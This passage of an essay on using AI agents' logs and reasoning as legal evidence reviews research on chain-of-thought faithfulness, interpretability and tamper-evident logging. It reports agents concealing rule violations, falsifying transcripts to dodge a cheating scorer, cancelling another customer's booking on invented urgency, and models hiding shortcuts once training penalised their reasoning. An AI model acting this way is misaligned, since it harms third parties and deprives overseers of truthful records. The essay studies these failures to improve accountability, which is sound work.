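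Other critics thought people would use internal evidence to find behavioural evidence. Once researchers understood a circuit, they could construct a situation in which the model visibly misbehaves. Greenblatt had already listed this as a good use, but warned that a determined search can make almost any model look bad. He also noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to expect definitive proof of scheming to come mainly from interpretability.

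The second premise is open to doubt because behavioural evidence doesn't always persuade people either. One commenter recalled that Google's Gemini had told a user to kill himself and thought the incident had made little difference. Another replied that European policymakers still cite the case as a reason to hold AI companies accountable.

A lawsuit over an agent's action differs from Greenblatt's main case because the third premise doesn't apply. The harm has already happened, and everybody can understand what it means to lose a place in a gym class. Internal evidence would only help to interpret a known act, and Redwood Research's essay gives it a minor or moderate role in supporting one reading of the behaviour over another. Yao would keep interpretability out of the courtroom altogether. The CHIVE results support Yao's position for tools that only read activations, but an intervention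 with proper controls is closer to a rerun, so courts have less reason to exclude it.

Investigators can also use a reading to choose their next experiment without asking anyone to trust the reading. If a tool suggested that Andrew's agent represented the stranger's booking as test data, they could rerun the agent with a booking record that clearly belonged to a real person. They could then count how often it cancelled the booking, and a jury could understand that result without knowing what an activation is.

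## The agent's stated reasoning as testimony

A jury could also understand a sentence that the agent wrote itself. If the log of Andrew's agent contained the line "the user wants this at any cost" just before the cancellation, Anthropic's lawyers would read it out as if a witness had said it. Andrew's lawyers would prefer the agent's reported remark about testing its capabilities, because he hadn't asked for a test. Either statement is evidence of the action's source only if the agent would have been less likely to write it had the action come from a different source.

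### Faithful, plausible and predictive explanations

An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it reports the factors that produced the output, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. "The user wants this at any cost" is plausible because people give reasons like it, but that doesn't make it faithful.

Most research on faithfulness concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two ways this text can go wrong. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model writes steps to justify an answer it has already reached. In a *spurious reasoning chain*, the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives an example of text that departs from the computation. A model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13,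 then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the correction, which happened outside the written reasoning.

An explanation can also help predict what a model will do. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by showing a second model the original question, the answer and the explanation, and asking it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. A predictive explanation may still leave out the cause that matters in a dispute. If Andrew's agent wrote "I keep trying until I get the booking", a reader could use that to predict its behaviour for other customers quite well, even if the agent kept trying only because of a line in the system prompt.

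*RFEval* (2026) defines faithfulness by two properties that researchers can check from the text alone. The reasoning must hold one position through to the answer, and it must influence the answer, so that inserting different reasoning changes the result. This definition is sensible for many purposes, but it doesn't settle where an action came from. An agent might write "the user wants this at any cost" because of a habit it learned in training, and then act on that sentence even though it is false.

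### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness plants a cause and checks whether the model owns up to it:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

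When a hint makes a model switch its answer, reasoning that leaves out the hint is incomplete. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the best-known results, which Yanda Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is no sign of honesty.

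In early 2026 Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, though a few of those switches may have happened by chance. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

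These figures look much better than those from 2025, but part of the difference comes from how the cases are judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three AI judges for cases the search had missed. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

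| Share of cases counted as acknowledging the hint | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Hints that appeal to someone's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hints presented as unethical information | 87.7% | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. The methods disagreed most about opinions, the kind of hint closest to a user's wishes. In 883 of the 2,034 cases with such a hint, the panel method found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 did not; the reverse happened twice. Their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models nearly always mentioned the opinion, but often didn't present it as a reason for their answer. Two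 experts using respectable methods could therefore read the same log and disagree about whether the agent had acknowledged its user's influence.

The full reasoning is more informative than the final answer, but users of closed models usually can't read it. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and nobody asked the models what had influenced them.

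Models also seem to omit some kinds of causes from their stated reasoning more often than others. Young cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A system prompt line such as "solve problems without asking" resembles a helpful hint, so an agent might follow it without mentioning it.

A more basic limitation in a dispute between user and developer is that the hint test keeps only cases where the hint changed the answer, so it measures how often models omit a real cause. A developer who relies on a line like "the user wants this at any cost" in the agent's reasoning needs to know how often a model credits its user when the user's wording made no difference. Suppose an agent writes such a line in 90% of the runs where the wording mattered. If it also writes one in 80% of the runs where the wording didn't matter, the likelihood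 ratio is only about 1.1, and the line is almost no evidence that the wording mattered. If the second figure is 10%, the ratio is 9. Researchers could estimate that second figure by planting hints that agree with the answer a model already gives and counting how often the model credits the hint.

### Contradictions without a planted hint

Models might explain themselves better in ordinary use than in tests with artificial hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, using 4,834 pairs of plain questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, contradicts itself.

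Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When they reversed the question, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. In the published example, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, but a model that relied on comparing hemispheres would have done so for both questions.

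Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

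The 0.04% figure measures inconsistency, not how often a model's explanations are wrong. The same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acknowledged only a quarter of the hints. Arcuschin and colleagues describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a perfectly consistent model can still give the wrong reason. They also can't fully rule out that the inconsistencies arise because rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. But using probes, they found that the model's leaning towards an answer was partly present in its activations before it began to reason, which favours the view that it was justifying an answer it already leaned towards.

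Investigators could use the same design on Andrew's agent, giving it one message that stresses urgency and another that says there is no hurry. If it cancelled the stranger's booking both times, citing the urgency in one case and the lack of any objection in the other, neither reason would be very credible.

### Do agents act on what they write?

An agent's stated reasoning might describe a decision it reached by some other process. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be after-the-fact justifications, and that it can store unfaithful reasoning in its memory. Investigators who find the same explanation in a transcript and a memory file therefore shouldn't count it as two pieces of evidence.

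There is good evidence that an agent's written reasoning sometimes steers its action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small Qwen models pairs of file-handling histories that differed in whether one file was locked. With no written reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 4 of 114 pairs. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for the version where the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43. For Qwen3.5-9B, the number rose from 9 to 41 of 104. In a harder version, where the lock changed partway through, the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history. Qwen3-8B's choice of whether to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

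So an agent may follow its own text even when the record in front of it contradicts that text. If Andrew asked only whether there was any way to move up, and the agent wrote "the user wants this at any cost" and acted on it, that sentence would accurately show how the agent decided to cancel. It would also show that the agent had invented the urgency, so the line Anthropic's lawyers wanted to read out would help Andrew.

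*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) studied agents in a simulated society and found that they generally carried out the decisions they stated, but often failed to draw those decisions correctly from their own reasoning. The measured gap between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the stated decision. A crude program that took the last matching phrase gave a very different result from an explicit tag in which the agent recorded its choice. A lawyer who looks for the last sentence that sounds like a decision is using much the same method as the crude program.

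The end of the reasoning may even have the least effect. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which corrupting individual steps stopped affecting the answer 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning. If that holds for agents, a remark just before the harmful tool call could affect that call less than a much earlier one.

Reasoning text can also contain something like an admission. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a currency-conversion agent, built from an official Google tutorial, that broke an explicit rule in its system prompt after a tool returned an unexpected response. In its reasoning, the agent identified the rule and a way to comply with it, but it broke the rule anyway. It also concealed the violation from the user and discussed the concealment in its reasoning.

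An agent's stated reasoning is useful even to someone who doubts that it gives the true motive. A model that writes out a rule correctly has access to that rule, so its developer can't easily blame the person who wrote the prompt for being unclear. But a reader of *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* objected that the quotations came from summaries of the reasoning, which tend to be vague, and that anyone who knows what they are looking for can find a quotation to support it. That objection would be much weaker if the investigators published every run and their rule for selecting quotations.

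### How training changes the record

Google learned by accident that training can easily affect what a model writes about its own conduct. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

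| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

With the penalty, the solutions showed more signs of shortcuts than before, but the model wrote less about them. Someone who saw only the 61% fall could therefore wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

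The change makes reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut much weaker evidence that the model took none. If a model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take, such reasoning was about 9 times as likely at the start of the run from a model that had taken no shortcut as from one that had (1/0.112). By the end, it was only 2.7 times as likely (1/0.364). An expert who testified that "there is no sign of a shortcut in the reasoning" would provide about a third as much evidence as before, and no one could tell this from the transcript.

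At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts in its reasoning, so developers have good reason not to train against that reasoning. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

It is less clear whether ordinary reinforcement learning does similar damage when nobody penalises the reasoning text. Young reports that after Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to exploit hints, the models acknowledged doing so in less than 2% of cases. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites 2026 work in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. Google's comparison run showed no such decline, but it measured how often the model wrote about shortcuts, not faithfulness in general. The effect probably depends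 on the task and the reward. An expert who relies on an agent's reasoning should therefore ask the developer whether any part of training scored that text, and whether anyone later measured how often the model took shortcuts without mentioning them.

### "I did it because the user asked"

Šekrst, whose study traced models' denials of consciousness to their training dialogues, uses those denials to ask when a machine's statement about itself counts as evidence for what it reports. Two conditions have to hold:

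- **Reference.** The statement must be about the system that produces it.
- **Causation.** The state it reports must have played a part in producing it.

Šekrst uses the weather to explain causation. You can learn about today's weather from somebody who looks outside and tells you it is raining, but not from a tape of the same sentence, even if it happens to be raining. The natural test for an agent's statement about its own state is whether the statement would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt had stayed the same.

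These conditions concern claims about inner states, and Šekrst tested them only on small models. With some adjustment, they also apply to an agent's claims about its reasons, such as "I did it because the user asked".

An agent's stated reasoning can misidentify either the agent or the user. "I" may not refer to the system that acted, for example if investigators question the replacement for a retired model, or if a different model wrote the summary of the reasoning. "The user" may also refer to another agent. OpenClaw labels the orders a subagent receives as coming from the user even when the main agent wrote them, so a subagent could truthfully write that the user had asked for a cancellation Andrew never mentioned.

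Causation is easier to test here than for consciousness, because the supposed cause of the cancellation is a message that investigators can change, whereas nobody can identify a conscious state independently of the model's reports about it. Investigators could replace Andrew's message with one that only asks whether moving up is possible, then record what the agent does and what reason it gives. This would depart from Šekrst's test, which requires a fixed prompt, because the sentence being tested is about the prompt.

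| Result with the milder message | What it suggests about "because the user asked" |
|---|---|
| The agent rarely cancels | The wording mattered, so the statement may be true |
| It cancels as often and gives the same reason | The agent gives this reason whatever the user wrote |
| It cancels as often and gives another reason | The reasons are interchangeable, and probably justify a decision made on other grounds |

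Šekrst adds that if a stage of training made a phrase the model's default, the phrase isn't admissible evidence unless researchers can show that its appearance depends on an internal state they can identify in some other way. "The user wants" could easily be such a phrase, since developers train assistants to work out what users want. Investigators can check this without rerunning anything, by counting how often the phrase appears before the agent's harmless actions. If it appears before every routine booking, it doesn't help explain why the agent made the cancellation.

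I would not exclude a sentence altogether for failing this requirement, as Šekrst would.

A stock phrase can still be a useful lead, and a court could admit it for that limited purpose without treating it as proof of motive.

### Asking the agent afterwards

When someone asks an agent after an incident why it acted, its answer can't have caused the action. Reasoning written beforehand may have, which is its one advantage over the later answer. If Andrew's agent made its remark about testing only after the cancellation, it was explaining a log that it could read.

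As with leading questions in court, the wording of a question can also determine the agent's answer. When Šekrst asked a small OLMo 2 model whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 attempts. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. Investigators should at least ask the question in opposing forms, such as "Did Andrew's message lead you to do this?" and "Would you have done this whatever he wrote?", and disregard the answers if the agent agrees with both.

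People aren't reliable about why they act either. Šekrst cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that people confidently explain their own behaviour even when they can't be tracking its real cause. Courts still hear these explanations, but they can cross-examine a person who remembers more about the event than the written record contains. An agent probably has no equivalent memory.

Training can improve a model's answers about its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour. They then gave the models the hint test, which was not part of the training, and asked whether removing the hint would change the answer. Both models did substantially better than before the training. The results were weaker and mixed when they trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words.

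A model trained to predict the effects of edits is more like an expert witness than an eyewitness, because it predicts the result of an experiment rather than recalling an event. That isn't necessarily a drawback, because researchers can measure how often its predictions are wrong. Nobody can do that for an untrained agent's account of a single event.

### The case for using the text

Investigators should still consider the agent's stated reasoning. It is the easiest source of hypotheses, and a wrong hypothesis does little harm if they then test it with an experiment. In the CHIVE tests, predictors that read only the transcript did as well as those that could also inspect the model's activations.

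According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that an agent's stated reasoning can be informative without being fully faithful. They distinguish reasoning that mirrors the model's computation exactly from reasoning that tends to reveal behaviour people care about. A monitor needs only the second kind, because it has to detect the behaviour, not explain it. Settling a dispute over an action's origin does require an explanation, so success at monitoring only partly carries over to such disputes.

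A stronger argument is that if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the steps have to appear somewhere in its text. METR (2025) discusses Google DeepMind research by Emmons and colleagues, which found that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. *Computation, Not Memory* offers newer evidence from agents, showing that Qwen3-8B used its written reasoning to keep track of a change in a file's lock. When the lock changed partway through and the model had to act without written reasoning, it tended to follow the outdated state. In 17 pairs it moved the file that was now locked, and in only 4 it moved the file that was now unlocked.

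This suggests that an agent's stated reasoning is more reliable about how it did something than about why. Finding a flaw in a gym's booking system probably takes many steps, and an agent would struggle to do it without writing some of them down. Deciding that a stranger's place doesn't matter may take no steps, so the reasoning may leave out the decision the court would most like to see.

The argument from difficulty also depends on how models work, which is changing. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of written steps. A model that can work out more internally has to write less. Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any other model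 as of October 2026, and nobody knew it at release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. A court would need evidence about the particular model that acted, since a finding about another model from a year earlier might no longer apply.

### What a transcript can support, with and without a rerun

On its own, a transcript is better evidence of what information the agent had than of why it acted. If the agent wrote before the cancellation that the place belonged to another customer, the developer could hardly argue that the model had missed this. A transcript can also reveal a misreading, because anyone can compare "the user wants this at any cost" with what the user typed. But it can't show that the misreading caused the cancellation, and if the text doesn't mention a motive, that is only weak evidence that the agent didn't have it.

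If the agent's log names a cause for its action, an expert can treat that statement as a prediction and test it by rerunning the agent with that cause changed. The agent made the statement before either party hired an expert, so testing it also leaves the expert less freedom to search for a change that happens to favour the client.

The test needs two stages, since a message may lead to a sentence and the sentence to an act. Investigators would first restart the agent just before the cancellation, with the sentence either left in or replaced by something neutral. They would then restart it just after the user's message and count how often it writes such a sentence, using the real message and a milder one. If the message affects the act only through the sentence, then

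P(act) = P(sentence) × P(act | sentence) + P(no sentence) × P(act | no sentence)

Suppose the agent cancels in 70% of runs where it writes "the user wants this at any cost" and in 10% of runs where it doesn't. Suppose also that it writes this sentence in 50% of runs after Andrew's real message and in 45% after the milder one. With these invented numbers, the cancellation rate is 40% after the real message and 37% after the milder one. The agent's sentence raises the rate by 60 percentage points, while Andrew's real wording raises it by 3.

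Both sides could quote that experiment accurately. The developer could say that the agent acted on its belief about what the user wanted, and the user could reply that the agent would have formed the same belief almost as often no matter what he wrote. The user's reply answers the question of where the action came from. For a Claude agent, though, only Anthropic could run the first stage on the full reasoning, because Andrew's copy is encrypted.

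## Explanations shaped by an interested party

Anthropic would then be running a test that could show its own model at fault. Everyone else who can supply evidence about the cancellation also stands to gain from a particular answer. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call this an *adversarial* context, in contrast to a *cooperative* one such as debugging, where everyone wants the most useful explanation. They observe that many papers on explanation methods implicitly assume cooperation, so a method that has worked well in research may still be unreliable when a defendant applies it.

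### What each party could change

The developer has the most freedom to shape an explanation. It holds the weights, the earlier checkpoints and the unencrypted reasoning, so it can choose the method and the model version, and keep an unfavourable result to itself. It can get a favourable explanation without falsifying anything. Mahale's defensible analyses of GPT-2 produced two contradictory accounts, one in 41% of cases and the other in 28%. Suppose a developer preferred the rarer account and its expert picked settings at random. The expert would have an 81% chance of finding that account at least once in five analyses (1 − 0.72⁵), and a 96% chance in ten. A report on only the analysis that produced it would be accurate but almost worthless as evidence. A list of every analysis the expert ran would reveal the selection, and an outsider who repeated the work with other settings might also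 reveal it.

A developer can control much of an outside investigation even when it cooperates. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms under which outsiders examined the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, on seven agreed questions. They could describe the general terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, but OpenAI engaged them itself.

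OpenAI also helped by sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice inviting the researchers back, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and its report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but anyone who depends on a company's invitation will feel the same pressure.

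Users and deployers can change records before anyone else sees them, for instance by rewording a message in a transcript or deleting a line from a system prompt. The best check is to compare the record with a copy that someone else holds, such as the gym's server log or the developer's stored prompts, if those haven't been deleted yet.

Reruns can also give investigators reason to suspect that a prompt was edited. Suppose, for illustration, that they restore an agent from the deployer's files and it cancels the booking in 1% of runs, but in 40% once they add "never come back without a result" to the prompt. The cancellation would then be 40 times as probable if the original prompt had contained that line. That would be a good reason to ask the developer for its copy of the prompt, but it wouldn't prove that anyone deleted the line. Other missing text could have the same effect, or the agent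 could have cancelled the booking without any such text, as it did in 1% of the reruns.

The agent writes much of the record itself. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident, always on a small scale. The agents' reasoning showed that they mistakenly believed an automated scorer would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Records that an agent can't write to, such as the logs of the website it used, would expose a false account of what it did.

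They would not expose a false reason. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), a study of text classifiers that explain their decisions, separates three questions: whether the input contains what the explanation mentions, whether that material supports the decision, and whether it caused the decision. The study's method did well on the first and partly succeeded on the second, but the third remains an open problem. The study concludes that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". Investigators would still have to rerun Andrew's agent to find out whether the idea of a test caused the cancellation.

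Lie detectors that read a model's activations are not yet a substitute. Goyal and colleagues trained such detectors on lies that four open-weight models told when a system prompt instructed them to. With the most data and full access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on lies of that type but only 0.67 on lies that arose in other ways, where 0.5 is chance. An agent's false excuse for deleting a booking would be another type of lie that the detectors weren't trained on.

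### Choosing among explanations that disagree

Bordt and colleagues wrote about systems that decide, for example, whether a person gets a loan, using a table of facts such as income and age. A *post-hoc* explanation is one that software works out after the decision, without requiring the model itself to be simple. They argue that such explanations can't do what the law wants from them:

1. The party that has to explain a decision usually built the system, and it benefits if the decision is hard to contest.
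2. Different explanation methods disagree about the same decision, and so do different settings of one method.
3. No ground truth settles which explanation is right.
4. The party can therefore pick the explanation that suits it, and nobody can prove that explanation wrong.
5. An examiner has to query the system even to check whether the explanation is consistent with it. Once she can do that, she should test the system directly and ignore the explanation.

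Their evidence of disagreement comes from simple, standard datasets. Four methods gave markedly different accounts of which facts mattered in a prediction of one person's income. For each person in a set of German credit records, they found more than 100 different answers to what would have changed the decision.

The choice of model also affects the explanation. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions agreed. On breast cancer data, explanations for a classifier that was 96% accurate were hard to tell from those for the same classifier trained on random labels. This result is the most worrying because it means a convincing explanation may not even show that the model has learned anything.

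Methods that look inside language models also give conflicting results. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations of circuit-finding methods on a small Llama model. For one task, two configurations gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections. The overlap they report works out to three shared connections. The two circuits failed to match the full model's answers about equally often (19% and 20% of the time), so an expert could defend either one in good faith.

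One reply is that many of these disagreements aren't real. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), disagreement between two methods is informative only if they share the same settings, including the baseline and the way they alter the input. Otherwise they compute different quantities and shouldn't be expected to agree. This is correct, but Bordt and colleagues had anticipated it. They object that the explaining party chooses which quantity to compute. The reply does suggest a remedy, which is for both sides to agree on the quantity before anyone computes it.

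Better methods may also reduce the disagreement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) presents a method whose circuits are at least as consistent across new samples of prompts as those of the leading method. But it doesn't help when the prompts follow a different sentence pattern. In GPT-2, the patterns for one grammar task fell into two groups, and circuits from one group had almost nothing in common with circuits from the other.

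Méloux and colleagues had found less sensitivity to wording, with circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapping by about 80% on average. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets. A court would ask about an individual prompt, so Wu and colleagues' less reassuring result is probably more relevant.

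The claim most open to challenge in a dispute over an agent is that there is no ground truth. It is convincing for a question such as "how much did each fact contribute?", because "contribute" can reasonably be defined in several ways. But "how often does the agent cancel the booking without this line in its prompt?" has a right answer that either side can measure. Experts can still argue about which line to change and what to replace it with, but not about whose method is correct.

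Testable questions like this also help when many explanations fit equally well. In the toy networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks grew, though it fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. If an expert can't show that an explanation is the only valid one, a court can still ask for a prediction based on it that could turn out to be wrong.

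Bordt and his co-author Ulrike von Luxburg later helped to give the argument a mathematical form. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Let F₁ be the set of possible models that make the observed prediction, and F₂ the subset that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if

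Rad(F₂) < Rad(F₁)

where Rad, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the models in a set can fit random noise. Merely ruling out some models isn't enough, because those that remain may be just as varied.

Günther and colleagues prove that, for several popular methods, explanations of sufficiently complex models are not informative. For instance, an explanation may consist of how steeply a model's output changes at one point. Without further assumptions, a reader can't infer anything useful from this about the model's behaviour elsewhere. The explanation becomes informative if the developer also guarantees that the model changes smoothly, or that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the point. These proofs concern tables of numbers, not agents, but they are a sensible reason to ask for results on many variants of Andrew's message instead of an explanation of one. The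 researchers also point out that a malicious provider can manipulate many of these methods.

An outsider would struggle to catch a false explanation by collecting examples. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor, or a group of users, who pool the decisions and explanations they receive and check them for consistency. This can take a very large number of queries, especially when the system has many inputs. *ExpProof* (2025) instead lets a company prove cryptographically that it computed an explanation correctly, with fixed settings, on a model it keeps secret. The proof doesn't show whether somebody has tampered with the model or whether the company picked a fair method.

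### Records outside the agent's reach

Reruns avoid many of these problems, but they start from a log that an interested party may have kept. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way of recording agents that assumes the suspects produce the record. It covers outside attackers who plant instructions, agents that act expecting an investigation, and people who control part of the logging system. HANSARD is only a proposed design, with no working system or field results.

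It would work roughly as follows:

1. Before the agents start, the deployer seals and publishes a list of what the system will record, which known channels it won't cover and how long it will keep the data.
2. Separate recorders, which the agents can't control, capture every call to a model, tool call, message between agents, change to memory and delegated task.
3. Each recorder numbers its entries and adds to each a *hash*, a short fingerprint that also depends on the previous entry. It continuously publishes fingerprints of the log.
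4. After an incident, investigators rerun the recorded events with some of them removed, and measure whether the harm still happens.

The fingerprints prove that nobody has altered the log since the recorder wrote it, but not that the log is complete. A recorder that never wrote down the cancellation would still produce a valid chain. The numbers can reveal such an omission if the recorder assigns them as tool calls occur. If the log then goes from 26 to 28, a call is missing, even if nobody can recover it.

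A log can be complete only for the channels it records, so an action through an unrecorded channel leaves no gap. A dishonest recorder could also invent a whole sequence. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent this within one organisation. They propose comparing logs from several organisations, since a false entry in the deployer's log would conflict with the gym's. They would also keep the fingerprints for years after deleting the content, because a lawsuit can outlast the EU's six-month minimum for keeping such logs. A party that still had a copy of the content could then use the fingerprints to prove that the copy was genuine.

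HANSARD records an agent's stated reasons but never treats them as causes. The sentence "the user wants this at any cost" would appear as something the agent wrote, with no link to the cancellation. This prevents an agent from shifting blame by writing an excuse, but it is probably too strict. *Computation, Not Memory* found that inserting different reasoning changed what agents did, so the text can be a cause even when it is false. A better rule would allow the link only if replacing the sentence in reruns changes how often the agent cancels.

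The design also limits in advance what investigators may conclude from each grade of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Strongest permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A story that fits the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed log, shown to be unaltered and complete, from one recorder | What the log recorded |
| E2 | E1 plus reruns, with stated uncertainty | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2 plus independent recorders in different organisations | Which person or company the act leads back to |

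The tiers investigators can reach depend on what the deployer set up beforehand. Andrew's agent ran without sealed recording, so under these rules every finding about it would be only a hypothesis, however many times it was rerun. That seems too strict, because if his transcript matched Anthropic's copy of the prompts word for word, two opposing parties would be vouching for the same record. The rule is easier to defend where only one party has a log and wants to use it to accuse another. Sardianos and colleagues would also withhold E2 from closed models that may change without notice, which would exclude many commercial agents.

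The general idea of linking records across agents has some experimental support. In the tests reported in *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), such links made it substantially easier to identify the agent behind a problem than using each system's own logs. The record had to connect an agent's authorisation to the message it received, its use of that authority and the final consequence. Keeping more detail wasn't enough by itself. Those tests evaluated a different system, so they don't show that HANSARD would work or how much it would slow agents down.

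### When many agents share an act

An act can be spread over so many interchangeable agents that removing any one of them would make no difference to the harm, so none is a but-for cause. Sardianos and colleagues call doing this deliberately *attribution laundering*. Halpern's definition of causation can still identify the agents involved, and HANSARD adds a number that measures how far the harm depended on their combination.

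Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of the harm when investigators remove a group of agents S and let the others carry on. If A is the set of all the agents, the *synergy residual* is

ρ = [v(A) − Σ v({a})] / v(A)

where the sum runs over the agents one at a time, and v(A) must be positive. Suppose two interchangeable agents can each cancel a booking. Removing one has no effect because the other does the job, but removing both prevents the harm. The residual is (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. Now suppose three agents work in series, so that one finds the flaw, the next gets the booking number and the last sends the cancellation. Removing any of them prevents the harm, and so does removing all three, which gives (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/1 = −2.

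A residual near 1 means that no single agent was decisive. A residual of zero or below typically means that individual agents could have prevented the harm. But a residual of zero doesn't rule out redundancy. If the two interchangeable agents depend on a third that finds the flaw, the three separate effects are 0, 0 and 1, and the residual is zero, the same as when a single agent acts alone. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed cases.

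Companies often run duplicate agents for reliability, so a high residual doesn't show that anyone intended to hide responsibility. It also isn't direct evidence about users and developers. Around 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and for most of them, removing that agent alone would probably have changed little. That wouldn't help OpenAI avoid responsibility, because it was running them all. The residual would matter more if the interchangeable agents belonged to different companies, because each company could truthfully say that the harm would have happened without its agents.

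HANSARD therefore reports causes, shares of responsibility and accountability separately. It calculates the shares using the Shapley value, which gives each of the two interchangeable agents a half and each of the three agents in series a third. It links agents to the people and companies behind them based on who delegated the work, who could have foreseen the harm and who could have stopped it.

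### Safeguards against a partisan analysis

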